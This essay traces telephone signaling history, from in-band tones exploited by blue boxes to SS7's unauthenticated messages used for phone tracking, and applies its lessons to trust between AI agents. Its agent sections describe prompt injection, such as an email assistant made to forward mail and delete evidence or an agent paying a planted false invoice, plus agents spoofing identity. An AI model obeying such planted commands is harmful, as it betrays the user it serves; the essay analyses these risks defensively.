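# What telephone signaling history teaches about trust between interconnected AI agents

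## Commands, content and trust in connected networks

Signaling is the exchange of messages by which a telephone network sets up, routes, bills and ends calls. For much of the twentieth century, telephone companies sent these messages down the same lines that carried callers' voices, and some callers learned to imitate them to make free calls. The companies responded by moving signaling onto a separate data network, which from the 1980s ran on a family of protocols called Signaling System No. 7, or SS7. Callers could no longer reach the controls, but SS7 had very few checks on who had sent a message. Any telephone company with a connection could send commands to the others, and in time some people used such connections to track phone users and intercept their calls and texts.

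AI agents are language models that take actions through software tools. Since 2024, software companies have been building connections through which these agents now use tools run by strangers and pass tasks to other firms' agents. Engineers designing these connections must decide which channel carries commands and whose commands to accept, as telephone engineers once did. Security writers have noticed the similarity. For instance, Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), introduces the security problems of language models by describing the old American telephone network. How far the similarity holds depends on a few ideas that are easiest to see in a single telephone call.

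### One long-distance call

A switch is a machine that joins one telephone line to another for the length of a call. No switch has a line to every telephone in a country, so switches also connect to each other, over lines called trunks. The US government's telecommunications glossary, FS-1037C (1996), defines a trunk as a single transmission channel between two switching centers or nodes. Engineers often use the word for the whole bundle of channels between neighboring switches, as Peter Dordal does in *Call Setup and Switching*, his Loyola University lecture notes.

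Suppose a woman in Madison, Wisconsin, calls her brother in Denver in the 1960s. Her local switch selects a neighboring switch in the right direction, takes a free trunk to it and passes on the number. That switch, perhaps in Chicago, stores the digits and does the same, and the process repeats until the last switch rings the brother's telephone. If a switch finds no free trunk, the switches behind it release theirs and the caller hears a fast busy signal. When the brother answers, a signal has to travel back to the first switch, which does the billing. When the woman hangs up, that first switch signals that its trunk is idle, and the remaining trunks on the path are released.

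Supervisory signals start and end a telephone connection and report its state, such as whether a trunk is free, the telephone has been answered or the caller has hung up. Address signals carry the destination. Ritchie and Menard (1978) make this distinction in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, an overview for the Bell System's technical journal, and add that supervision has to run in both directions, whereas the address usually travels only forward. An older Bell paper, Breen and Dahlbom's *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (1960), compares switching to the telephone system's "giant brain" and signaling to its "nerve system".

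In the 1960s nearly all of these messages went in-band. The trunk that would carry a caller's voice first carried the signals to set up the call, as tones in the range of the human voice. This was cheap and suited the machinery of the time, but it was slow. Ritchie and Menard put the connection time for a call over several trunks at 10 to 20 seconds, most of it signaling. Because customers used the same circuits, in-band signaling was also, in their words, "susceptible to fraud". The equipment at the far end of a trunk could not distinguish a switch's tone from the same tone out of a customer's mouth, so it reacted to both.

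With out-of-band signaling, the Madison switch sends a data message about the same call over a separate link between the switches' computers, which no customer's line touches. If the brother's telephone is busy, the switches can detect this before any of them reserves a trunk for the conversation. Once the two are talking, the trunk carries only sound. The switches transmit any note the woman whistles to Denver as sound, rather than acting on it as a signal.

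Signaling between a house and its local switch stayed in-band. Dordal points out that there is usually only one pair of wires between them, so the digits a customer dials have to share it with her voice. This seldom did much harm, because a customer is entitled to choose which number she calls, and the switch knows which line the digits came from and can bill that line. The trunks were a problem because a channel open to customers also carried commands that only a switch should give. In-band signaling is therefore dangerous to the extent that the channel carries commands that the people who can reach it have no right to give.

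### An agent and its tools

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can't send an email or move money. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program, often called a harness, and gives it tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, reading a web page or paying a bill. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model outputs a request for an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop stops when the model reaches the goal or meets some other stopping condition.

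Suppose Anna asks her agent to find the electrician's invoice and pay it. The model requests a search of her mailbox, and the harness runs the search and adds the text of three emails to the model's context. The model picks out the invoice and requests a payment, and the harness sends that request to a bank. In telephone terms, Anna's instruction and the two tool requests are the signaling, and the emails are the conversation, which the system should carry and use but not obey.

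But the emails arrive in the same stream of text as Anna's instruction. If one of them contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may act on it. This is called prompt injection. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) gives the example of an email assistant that obeys a message telling it to forward its owner's most interesting mail to a stranger and then delete the evidence. Schneier traces this to the fault that made the free telephone calls possible: "data and control used the same channel." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes the usual defenses as attempts to overlay a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not inherently make one.

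Telephone networks and networks of AI agents differ in at least two important ways. A telephone switch responded to a small, fixed set of tones, so engineers could list every command and give them all a separate channel. An agent takes its commands as sentences, and almost any sentence might be one. The victims are also different, because a caller who imitated a switch cheated the telephone company, while a stranger who plants a command in an email cheats a user who only asked her agent to read her mail.

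Anna might have chosen her mailbox and bank, but agents increasingly also use tools and other agents whose operators their owners have never dealt with. Two open standards govern much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, connects AI applications to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched, lets independent agents find each other and hand over tasks, even when different organizations run them. The same body now hosts both standards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). They cross different boundaries, though their shared host makes them easy to confuse. Through MCP, an unfamiliar operator supplies a tool, while through A2A it supplies another agent, which may bring in its own tools and agents.

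### Two questions for every system

It is possible to ask the same things of a trunk line in 1965, an SS7 link in 2010 and an agent's connection in 2026:

1. Can the system mistake a user's content for a command?
2. Can the receiver of a command tell who issued it, and whether that party was entitled to?

For agents, "user" needs a slightly broader meaning, because the content may come from a web page, an email or a tool's output rather than from the person at the keyboard.

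A separate channel for commands prevents a network from treating speech as a signal, but it does not ensure that whoever sends a command has the right to give it. *Public Telephone Network and Internet Trustworthiness*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), mentions a plumber who set a competitor's telephone number to forward to his own. Customers who dialed the competitor reached the plumber and gave him the work without knowing. No switch had treated speech as a signal. The network carried out a real forwarding instruction as designed, but the plumber had no right to give it. Even on a separate, secured channel, the instruction would still have worked if the equipment did not check whose number it was.

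The same thing can happen with agents. A hotel's booking software might ignore free text and accept cancellations only as structured requests from other companies' agents, so text in an email or web page can't trigger one. Then a correctly structured request to cancel Anna's room arrives from an agent that describes itself as Anna's. If the software can't check that description, she loses the room. Security people call such a description a self-asserted identity, meaning a claim about who the sender is, or what it can do, that the receiver can't check.

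The designers of SS7 put commands out of callers' reach but did little about this second problem. In a 1999 chapter, the National Research Council credited out-of-band signaling with helping to prevent the frauds of the 1960s and 1970s. It also described SS7 as a system for "a closed community", with minimal safeguards, that a much larger community had since come to use.

### Who is asking, whether they may, and whether they behave

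Checking who issued a command is separate from checking whether they were entitled to issue it, and computer science has for decades called the first authentication and the second authorization. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), a paper from Digital Equipment Corporation, describes a guard in front of every resource, whether a file, a device or a running program. When a request arrives, the guard first authenticates it by establishing its source ("Who said this?"). The guard then checks authorization by consulting a rule, often just a list of the parties with permission ("Who is trusted to access this?"). NIST, the US standards institute, defines the terms similarly. Its glossary describes authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, and authorization as verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity".

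The hotel needs to check that the request came from Anna's agent and to let only that agent cancel Anna's room. If it does just one of these, someone else could still cancel her room, either by claiming to be her agent or because the hotel lets any guest's agent cancel any room.

Authentication is fairly easy when the requester is at the other end of the wire. It gets hard when requests pass through intermediaries, as they do in both telephone and agent networks, and here the 1992 paper is unusually helpful. It has a notation for one party quoting another. If *A* and *B* are two parties and *s* is a statement, then

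*A* | *B* says *s*

means that *A* says that *B* says *s*. From this, the paper warns, it does not follow that *B* said anything, since *A* "could be mistaken or lying". To get from the quotation to the original the receiver needs a further premise, that *A* *speaks for* *B*. Where that holds, the receiver may treat whatever *A* says as though *B* had said it. The paper also has a rule about where the premise can come from. *B* may grant it, by saying that *A* speaks for *B*. *A* can't simply award it to itself.

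When a relay company carries messages between two telephone operators, the receiving operator may know for certain that a message came from the relay, because the two share a link and a contract. But if the message names a distant operator as its source, the link alone gives the receiver only the relay's word for that. If the receiver acts on the message, it assumes that the relay speaks for every operator behind it, whether or not anyone wrote that assumption down. This is hop-by-hop authentication, in which each party checks its immediate neighbor and takes the original sender on trust. In end-to-end authentication, the final receiver can check who first issued the message, whatever relays it crossed, usually by means of a digital signature. Lampson and colleagues note that a receiver can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be confident that the signer sent it.

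These matters are far from settled for AI agents. NIST's cybersecurity center put out a draft paper asking industry and government how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision, as Biometric Update reports in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A chain of agents makes the relay problem worse because each agent may reword the task before passing it on. A signature can show that Anna wrote a particular sentence, but not that the fourth agent's request matches what she meant.

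Conduct also matters, meaning whether a party with a proven identity and valid permission uses that permission honestly. A mobile operator needs some information about where a foreign visitor's phone is in order to deliver calls to it. An employee of that operator who looks up the same information to track a former spouse passes every identity check, and very likely the permission check too. A travel company's agent with real authority to book Anna a hotel for up to $200 would pass the same checks even if it always picked the hotel that pays the company a commission.

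A misbehaving operator or agent is caught, if at all, by somebody who checks the records afterwards. For this reason Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, adds auditing to authentication and authorization, and argues that security outside computers "depends more on police than on locks". People accept weak locks because burglars go to prison often enough that burglary is not worth the risk. That seems right, but it is a problem for any network that crosses borders, because the victim may not be able to reach any authority with power over the operator or agent that misbehaved.

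Conduct also connects the two questions. Lampson lists hostile people or programs "giving bad instructions to good but gullible programs" among the standard dangers, and notes that the instructions can pass through several gullible programs in a row. Anna's agent is such a program if a sentence planted in her mail can redirect it. Suppose it reads an email with a false invoice and an order to pay at once, then asks the bank to make the payment. The bank correctly authenticates the agent and confirms that Anna allowed it to make payments. But the command came from a stranger who has no account at the bank and never contacted it, and neither check was designed to detect that.

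## 1950s to 1980s: Control signals leave the voice line

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T and the companies it owned, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. Their early automatic switches signaled to each other with direct current. A switch reported that a caller had hung up, for instance, by changing the level or direction of the current on the line. Nobody could imitate these signals by making sounds into a telephone.

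Direct current became useless for signaling on long routes once Bell adopted carrier systems, which fit many conversations onto one line by giving each its own band of frequencies. Ritchie and Menard explain that these systems forced engineers to use alternating current instead. Each channel covered roughly the range of a human voice, and an alternating current in that range is a sound in electrical form, so anyone with a telephone could produce the same signals.

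### What the tones told a switch

Bell's long-distance network came to rely on two tone systems. The single-frequency system handled supervision with one high tone that was either on or off. Both ends of an idle trunk sent the tone continuously. It stopped when a call started and returned when the call was over and the trunk was free. The multifrequency system carried the telephone number, sending each digit as two simultaneous tones from a set of six. The fifteen possible pairs were enough for the ten digits and a few control signals.

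Bell's engineers worried mainly about accidental false signals. A customer's voice might contain the supervisory note, and the switch would then cut off the call, which engineers called a talk-off. To make this rarer, they built receivers that reacted only when the note stood out from the other sound on the line. A person could still trigger these receivers on purpose by producing a clean, steady version of the note.

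Automation had also removed the human operator, the one participant who might have objected. When the US Congress passed its main telephone law in 1934, an operator still had to connect each long-distance call and work out the charge. By the 1960s customers could dial these calls themselves, and machines recorded the charges. Judge Hughes, dissenting in the Fifth Circuit's *Kenneth Herbert Hanna and Nathan Modell v. United States of America* (1968), a case about a Miami bookmaker, observed that the new system gave callers more privacy and the telephone company less security than the old one had.

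The design was also public. Bell's engineers described it in their technical journal, including the frequencies, and a 1950 advertisement printed the digits as notes on a musical staff. The system's safety had always depended on outsiders having neither a reason nor the equipment to play the notes, rather than on secrecy, though publishing the details looks careless in hindsight.

### Phreaks, bookmakers and businessmen

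Phone phreaks were people who explored the telephone network for fun, and some made free calls. Phil Lapsley's website, History of Phone Phreaking, dates the hobby's start to the late 1950s and its best years to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Phreaks worked out how the network routed calls by listening to its clicks and beeps. They also read Bell's journals and searched the company's trash for documents. In the interview *Their only crime was curiosity*, Lapsley traces the earliest case he could find to 1955, though he doubts it was the first. By 1962, he says, a group of Harvard students understood the system so well that many telephone experts could not have followed them ten years later.

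A device called the blue box made this knowledge unnecessary. The first one AT&T found, in 1961, happened to be blue, according to Gum and Oxford in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in the company's magazine from about 1978. It was a simple box with 12 or 13 push buttons that reproduced the network's tones, so its owner could do much of what a long-distance operator did at a switchboard. The machines that recorded charges did not register calls made with it.

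Rosenbaum's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (1971), an article in Esquire magazine, increased public interest. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak read it and built and sold blue boxes some years before they founded Apple, making about $6,000 according to Jobs's New York Times obituary. The boxes also suited bookmakers, because a call that escaped the billing equipment left no record. Some opponents of the Vietnam War argued for free calls as a protest, because telephone bills included a federal tax. In 1978, AT&T's head of security told a television interviewer that the users were mostly aged 25 to 55 and included doctors, lawyers and businessmen.

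The losses were smaller than the publicity suggested. Gum and Oxford put the Bell System's losses from all toll fraud at some $27 million in the previous year. They put provable losses to electronic devices at about $1 million a year, less than 4 percent of that total, but acknowledged that the real figure could be many times higher. The other two main types of fraud were calls on invalid credit card numbers and calls charged to a third party who had never agreed to pay.

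Some fraud needed no equipment. *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, an April 1978 newspaper article, describes callers who told an operator that a pay phone had swallowed a dollar and had it credited to their home bills. Others made a short long-distance call and then claimed to have misdialed. The article gives 1977 as a record year for fraud, with the same loss of about $27 million.

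### Greenstar and the prosecutions

AT&T began looking for blue box calls in the early 1960s and started a secret monitoring program, Greenstar, in 1962. *Exploding the Phone*, Lapsley's history of phreaking, reports that the program eventually tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them.

Greenstar was partly a survey to find out whether the fraud was common enough to justify spending a billion dollars on repairing the network, or whether, as Lapsley puts it in the interview, only twenty people in the world knew the trick. William Caming, AT&T's lawyer for privacy and fraud, judged the monitoring to be legal, but the company kept it secret because callers who knew about it might have evaded it and skewed the statistics. The public learned of the program only through congressional hearings in 1975. Gum and Oxford, who don't use the name Greenstar, describe automatic test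 equipment on long-distance trunks in the same period and call privacy "a prime consideration". That description is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million recordings, even if a machine made them.

After finding a suspicious line, the company still had to prove that somebody was using a blue box on it. Late in 1965 an AT&T official in New York noticed something odd about a line in Miami. The local security manager recognized the subscriber, Kenneth Hanna, as a bookmaker. In 27 days somebody had placed more than 500 calls from Hanna's telephone to directory assistance in other cities. An engineer attached a counter that registered each time the supervisory tone appeared on the line. The tone alone was not proof, because a high-pitched scream could come close to it. The engineer therefore added a tape recorder that ran for 35 to 45 seconds at a time. The recorder stayed on the line for about three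 weeks and captured both the tones and Hanna's dealings with another bookmaker in New York.

Federal law at the time forbade intercepting a telephone message and disclosing it without the sender's permission. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first threw out the convictions on that ground, reasoning that Congress might prefer to let the company lose some tolls rather than have its employees listen in. The court later reversed itself and upheld the convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969). Justices Fortas and Douglas dissented, pointing out that the company had intercepted more than it needed to detect the fraud.

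By then Congress had passed a new wiretapping law with an exception for telephone companies protecting their property. In *United States of America v. Michael William Clegg* (1975), the Fifth Circuit accepted a more restrained version of the same method. A device on Clegg's lines in Texas logged more than two hundred blue box calls over about four months, and the company recorded only the ringing and greetings of fifteen to twenty of them, enough to identify the voice. The company could probably have had Clegg arrested within days, but the court allowed the delay because an early arrest might have warned the blue box manufacturer and other users. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1053*, part of a guide for federal prosecutors, cites the case in explaining that companies may intercept portions of such calls.

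Even with lawful recordings, prosecutors had to show who had used the blue box. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony about a 1973 investigation in Las Vegas, in which a local telephone company gave the FBI about 32 numbers over six months. Computer printouts had shown calls such as a half-hour call to an airline's information line, and the company's attorney said nobody talks to an airline for that long. Five cases went to prosecution. The US attorney turned down seven more, including one against a man whose wife used his homemade box to call her mother in Miami once a week.

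The agents in Las Vegas preferred to enter a home while the device was in use, and the city's wide streets and low buildings helped them get there in time. An FBI agent who had worked in Chicago for ten years thought this would be almost impossible in a high-rise. Caming told the same commission that identifying the caller had been a serious problem in most of the thousand or so cases AT&T had handled over a decade. The investigation of one conspiracy required the cooperation of 14 Bell companies and two others, and led to 20 arrests.

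The witnesses wanted Congress to ban making the devices, possessing them, and even publishing plans for them. By about 1978, possession alone was illegal in 35 states. According to Gum and Oxford, police arrested 160 people for using such devices in 1976, courts convicted 144 of them, and investigators seized 168 blue boxes. These prosecutions may well have deterred people, but they didn't change how a switch responded to the right tones, so the next person with a blue box could still make free calls until somebody noticed the pattern on that line too.

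AT&T's magazine interviewed an unnamed former phreak, who argued that the company could make almost all blue boxes useless at the source for less than it spent on security staff. He wasn't a neutral witness, and he didn't describe the method. He was right that the fault lay in the network, but a full repair would have cost a billion dollars, equal to a thousand years of provable electronic losses at the 1978 rate, or about 37 years of toll fraud of every kind. The company could reasonably decide to keep pursuing individual callers unless the repair became much cheaper or brought other benefits.

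### A data link for the switches

In May 1976 a new signaling system, which Bell called Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), linked a long-distance switch in Madison, Wisconsin, with one in Chicago. The common channel is a single data link that carries the signals for many trunks, so the trunks themselves don't have to carry tones to set up calls.

When a call for Chicago reached the Madison switch, its processor chose a free trunk and sent a message with a label for that trunk and the number the caller wanted. The message usually passed through one or two signal transfer points, computers that relayed signaling but carried no voices. Meanwhile, the Madison switch had to check that the trunk worked. Under the old system, the arrival of the tones had shown this. Under CCIS, the switches could set up a call correctly over the data link and still leave two people connected by a dead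 line. Madison therefore sent a test tone down the trunk, Chicago looped it back, and Madison confirmed over the data link that the path was good. Further data messages reported when somebody answered, so that charging could begin, and when the call ended.

In a companion article to Ritchie and Menard's, C. A. Dahlbom and J. S. Ryan compared setup times for a connection over three trunks, the kind that accounted for about 85 percent of long-distance traffic. Setup took about 10 seconds with electromechanical switches and tones, and would take one to two seconds with electronic switches and CCIS. Dahlbom and Ryan credited most of the improvement to the signaling.

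Bell could not have made this change in 1962, regardless of what Greenstar found. Most of its switches were electromechanical and set up calls with relays and moving contacts. They could not look up a particular trunk and act on a data message about it. Ritchie and Menard write that years of study had failed to produce a viable replacement for the tones on this equipment, partly because the tones suited the old machinery so well and partly because Bell had invested so much in it. Switches controlled by a stored computer program, then still in development, would make the change possible because their processors could send messages directly to one another.

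Among its older switches, Bell could practically convert only those that already had a processor for translating telephone numbers. Limited capital and factory capacity at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, held conversions to about thirty a year. A trunk could use CCIS only when the switches at both ends had it, so the first few conversions helped few calls. Each later conversion helped more, because the switch connected to more switches that already had CCIS.

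By the end of 1981, CCIS linked more than 160 long-distance switching offices and served over 400,000 trunks through 24 signal transfer points, according to *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982), a Bell Labs overview. That year, Bell also began extending it to the local switches that serve customers' homes.

### Was it done to stop phreaking?

In the popular version of this history, phreaks beat the old signaling system and the telephone company built a new one to keep them out. The engineers who built it gave fraud a smaller part. In their 1978 overview, Ritchie and Menard list four faults in the tones:

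| Fault | What it meant in practice |
|---|---|
| Slow speed | Signaling took up most of the time needed to connect a call over several trunks |
| Few signals | Switches could exchange a call's status and destination, but little else, and could signal almost nothing during a call |
| Interference and fraud | Sounds on customers' circuits could act as signals, and a failed carrier system could set off many false ones at once |
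| Cost | Every voice channel needed fairly complex signaling equipment at both ends |

One item in this list covers both fraud and equipment failures unrelated to phreaks. The other three faults would have existed even if every customer had been honest.

The dates also count against the popular version. Bell tried common channel signaling on a commercial route as early as 1922, using one telegraph circuit that could carry the signals for 30 trunks. The system ran between New York and Philadelphia into the 1940s. It did not spread widely because few routes had enough trunks to justify the cost, and its mechanical parts were expensive to maintain. Engineers returned to the idea in the early 1960s, years before Rosenbaum's article made blue boxes famous, because they expected computer-controlled switches to make it practical.

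International engineers followed a similar path. After the first transatlantic telephone cable opened in 1956, AT&T and the British, German and French post offices designed a shared signaling system for it. A modified version became Signaling System No. 5, an in-band standard of the CCITT, the international committee in which telephone administrations agreed on technical rules. During the committee's studies of 1960 to 1964, several members doubted that No. 5 would be enough for a large automatic network. Dahlbom and Ryan list the members' main reservations, which do not include fraud: long waits after dialing, late answer signals, too few signals, address signals in only one direction, and slow signaling generally.

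The committee therefore began work on No. 6. Some members wanted to keep conventional methods, while AT&T and others favored a separate channel. They first compromised on a mixture of the two, but by a later meeting in Stockholm most had come to favor a fully separate channel. The CCITT approved the specification in 1968 and, after field trials, a revised version in 1972. CCIS was the Bell System's domestic version of the same design.

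The order in which Bell converted its switches also suggests that stopping blue boxes was not its main goal. In another article from 1978, the planners Bohacek, Kalro and Tomko explain that they originally chose which switches to convert first by aiming for the greatest savings on equipment, then changed to a computer method that maximized the number of trunks using CCIS each year. Their formula had no term for where people were using blue boxes, which a company trying above all to stop them would probably have given some weight.

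Fraud was still a real motive for CCIS, although the project had enough other reasons to go ahead without it. Greenstar shows that AT&T was worried enough about blue boxes in 1962 to ask whether they justified a new network. Engineers writing in a public journal may also have preferred not to dwell on a weakness that people were still exploiting. Dahlbom and Ryan promised that in a network using only CCIS, fraudulent manipulation "is eliminated", and the 1982 overview lists better security from fraud as one of the system's four advantages, along with economy, speed and flexibility.

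The cost makes this even more plausible. Bell expected CCIS to reduce its capital spending overall, mainly because it would no longer need tone equipment at both ends of every long-distance channel. One signaling link could normally serve up to 1,500 trunks. The calculation included the signaling network and the conversion of older switches. Bell was buying new electronic switches for other reasons, so it never had to justify a billion-dollar repair by the value of the free calls it would prevent.

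### What the change left in place

The tones disappeared slowly. Bell planned for CCIS to handle about 80 percent of the trunks between its long-distance offices by 1985, with the rest still on older methods. The tones lasted longer abroad. In 1978 No. 5 was in use on every undersea cable and on international satellite circuits, and callers were still exploiting it in the early 1990s, by which time they could generate the tones with home computers.

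Pay phones had a similar weakness. They signaled each deposited coin with a sound on the caller's line, and a pocket-sized device called a red box could imitate it. Moving switch-to-switch signals to a data link did not fix this, because the coin tones still traveled over a part of the connection that the customer could reach.

Frauds that relied on a false statement rather than a false tone also survived. A caller who gave a stolen credit card number was otherwise using the billing system as intended. Better signaling could help only indirectly. Ritchie and Menard expected that equipment for automating operator services would use CCIS to check the card number, or the details of a call charged to a third party, against a database before connecting the call. If it worked, this would reduce a category of known losses larger than those from the blue box. The data link only carried the query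 and the response, and somebody still had to decide which claims to check.

### Who could send a message

Nobody planned similar checks for the switches themselves. Each 28-bit CCIS signal unit included 8 check bits that let the receiver detect transmission errors. If noise damaged a unit, the receiver discarded it and the sender retransmitted the message. When a message made no sense at that stage of a call, the receiving switch could reply with a "confusion signal", and the previous switch would try the call again. These measures dealt with noise and malfunction. They would not have stopped somebody who could send properly formed messages on the link, because the check bits depend only on the contents of the message and not on who wrote it.

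The "Security arrangements" section of Dahlbom and Ryan's article is entirely about keeping the service running when a link fails. It describes duplicate links, backup links and a second signal transfer point in each region. This was a sensible priority because a single broken link could now disrupt signaling for many hundreds of trunks. The designers therefore aimed for no more than one interruption longer than two minutes in ten years. But "security" here meant that messages would arrive, and the designers took for granted that the sender was allowed to send them.

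A switch identified the source of a message largely by the wire it arrived on. A signal transfer point noted the incoming link, read part of the trunk label and looked up the outgoing link in a stored table. The switch at the far end then matched the label to one of its own trunks. In effect, the receiver trusted the relay, and the relay trusted whatever was attached to its links. This was reasonable in the American network of 1976 because the Bell System owned or controlled the equipment at every point on the path. An outsider would have needed to get into a telephone building or tap a dedicated data circuit, which was much harder than playing a tone into a handset.

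The international version depended on similar familiarity. Eleven telephone administrations and operating companies took part in the field trials of No. 6, and their engineers had negotiated the details in Stockholm, New York, Tokyo, Prague and Florence. Most countries had a single national telephone authority. A false message from one of them would have caused an incident between institutions that knew each other well and had to keep working together.

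The CCITT approved the first specifications of its successor, SS7, in 1980. SS7 was designed for digital networks, with links more than twenty times as fast as the original 2,400 bits per second, and it could handle database queries and new services as well as call setup. An SS7 message carries addresses for both its sender and its destination, but the original design gave the receiver no cryptographic way to verify the sender's address. It relied on each telephone company to connect only trustworthy parties and to send only messages it was entitled to send.

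## 1980s to 2019: SS7 opens to more operators and is abused

Trusting SS7's members suited the 1980s, when there were few of them. By 2017 there were about 800 officially recognized mobile operators, and many other companies bought or resold access to SS7. This comes from CSRIC's *Legacy Systems Risk Reductions* (2017), a report by an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies. A Washington Post story, reprinted by HeraldNet as *Research finds cellphone security flaws* (2014), puts the number of companies with access in the thousands.

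### Competition, roaming and text messages

Competition law was a major reason more operators gained access to SS7. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 made established telephone companies open their networks to new competitors, and other countries were deregulating too. A new company could hardly sell telephone service without SS7, because it needed it to connect its customers' calls to other companies' customers. CSRIC approves of the policy but says that it "dramatically lowered" the barrier to access.

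Mobile phones brought more companies into the signaling network. Customers expect their phones to work abroad, which is called roaming, so an operator needs a signaling path to at least one operator in each country its customers visit. Large operators often connect directly, while smaller ones pay an interconnect provider to relay their messages, and a message may pass through several of these providers. Some newcomers from the internet business rent the whole arrangement instead of negotiating all the roaming contracts themselves. Text messaging brought in still more companies as businesses began to send flight updates, account information and password resets to their customers' phones.

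Companies that carried calls over the internet needed gateways to SS7 to reach ordinary telephones. A March 2001 technical note from the National Communications System (2001), a US government office concerned with keeping telephone service running in emergencies, warned that SS7 had until then been a closed network behind physical barriers. It estimated that testing SS7 equipment properly takes at least six months, but some vendors were selling gateways after four to six months of development and testing combined. An intruder who came in through one of these gateways might inject false messages or disrupt switches in several networks at once.

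According to industry guidance reprinted in the same note, relay points between networks generally read only the parts of a message needed for routing. Nobody routinely examined the full content of every message, and probably nobody could, according to the guidance.

### The warnings of 1997 to 2001

Sean Donelan, who worked for a data company in St. Louis, had raised this problem in November 1997 on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. Donelan asked whether an insurance company or university that files the paperwork to become a telephone company is a user or a telephone company. SS7 offered no good way to decide, because its designers had expected only a few trusted participants. Donelan judged the network "far more risky than anything Capt. Crunch could do with his whistle", a reference to a phreak who made free calls with a toy whistle.

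Donelan also explained why the telephone companies were not more worried. They trusted one another to send only customer numbers they had already checked, and their very complicated contracts set out who was liable if somebody broke that trust. Internet providers had simple contracts because they trusted nobody. Jay Ashworth, replying on the same list, mostly agreed, but added that a problem becomes a different one when it grows tenfold.

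Equipment makers and standards bodies came to the same view. Ericsson's *Enhancements on the extended Proposal for Securing MAP Based Transmission* (2000), written for engineers designing third-generation mobile networks, describes the global SS7 network as "open to major compromise". It says that outsiders could read, alter, inject or delete messages, and that the weakest point might compromise the whole network. The introduction to *3G Security; Network Domain Security; MAP application layer security* (2001), from the standards body 3GPP, says that people had not considered the lack of security a problem while SS7 belonged to a small number of large institutions, but that "this is no longer the case".

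The 2001 specification offered a remedy in which operators would agree on cryptographic keys, so that a receiver could verify where a message came from and whether anyone had changed it. According to the specification, this is fully useful only if all interconnected operators adopt it. An operator that installed the protection but still accepted unprotected messages would remain open to forgeries, and one that refused them would cut off partners who had not yet upgraded. The first operators to pay for the protection would therefore have gained very little. In 2014, the mobile parts of SS7 still had no authentication in ordinary use.

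By 2000, security was clearly a concern to some engineers in the standards bodies, but they had no power to make hundreds of operators act together. Later accounts often say, not quite accurately, that nobody thought about security as SS7 grew. EFF, the American digital rights group, writes that it was "still not a concern" when standards bodies added the mobile protocols in the 1990s and 2000s.

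### What a foreign network has to be able to do

SS7 gave operators a great deal of power over each other's customers, and most of that power had a legitimate purpose. Suppose Lena, who lives in Berlin, flies to Paris and switches on her phone. Her German operator keeps a master record of her number, the services she pays for, her call forwarding settings and the network now serving her. The French operator reports that her phone has arrived. The German operator updates the record and sends back a copy of her details, so the French operator knows which services she can use.

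When Lena's mother calls her from Berlin, the German operator has to find out how to reach Lena in Paris, and the French operator has to know which of its antennas is closest to her phone. The area served by one antenna is called a cell. In *SS7*, slides for a talk at a German hacker conference in December 2014, Tobias Engel explains that anyone who learns which cell a phone is in can look up the cell's position in a database. In a city, this can show which street a person is on.

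Lena may also dial a Berlin number without the country code, as she would at home, and a French switch would misread it. Her home operator can therefore have the French switch query it before connecting her calls, so that it can correct the number. When her phone moves from one switch's area to another's, the new switch may also need the key that encrypts her call.

Roaming therefore requires that one company be able to ask another where a person is, change where her calls and texts go, intervene in the calls she makes, and obtain the key that protects them. A spy who wants to do these things can send the same requests, without breaking anything. The only difference is that the French operator is entitled to ask about Lena because it is serving her, while an operator in a country she has never visited is not.

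Most networks answered both. Engel found that the equipment holding visitors' records usually accepted requests from anywhere, and that home operators accepted some changes to a subscriber's record without checking that she was in the network requesting them. That check would have been easy, since the home operator already knows which network is serving her. Checking that she has arrived in a new network is harder, because the home operator has only that network's announcement to go on. If the announcement is false, her calls and texts go to whoever made it. In the terms Lampson and colleagues used in 1992, the home operator assumes that any network on SS7 speaks for any subscriber it names.

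Some checks existed but gave little protection. American rules require operators to locate emergency callers to within 300 meters, and networks added a precise location service for this purpose. A gateway authenticated the emergency services and police forces that used it. According to Engel, someone with SS7 access could bypass the gateway and request a phone's location directly from the visited network. That network's equipment verified only the sender's address, which the sender had written into the message.

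### Hamburg and Ukraine, 2014

In August 2014 the Washington Post reported that several companies were selling governments systems that could locate almost any mobile phone in the world through SS7, and that dozens of countries had bought them. Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl of Security Research Labs, then separately looked for further weaknesses. They presented their results that December in Hamburg at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference.

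Engel had tracked several people, with their permission, by looking up their nearest cell once an hour for about two weeks. Nohl recorded an encrypted text message from the phone of Thomas Jarzombek, a German politician who had agreed to the experiment, and decrypted it with a key that the network supplied on request. HeraldNet reports that Nohl tested more than 20 networks, including T-Mobile in the United States, and that the technique worked on every one. The researchers found no sign that anyone was selling the interception methods widely, though Engel doubted that they were the first to notice them.

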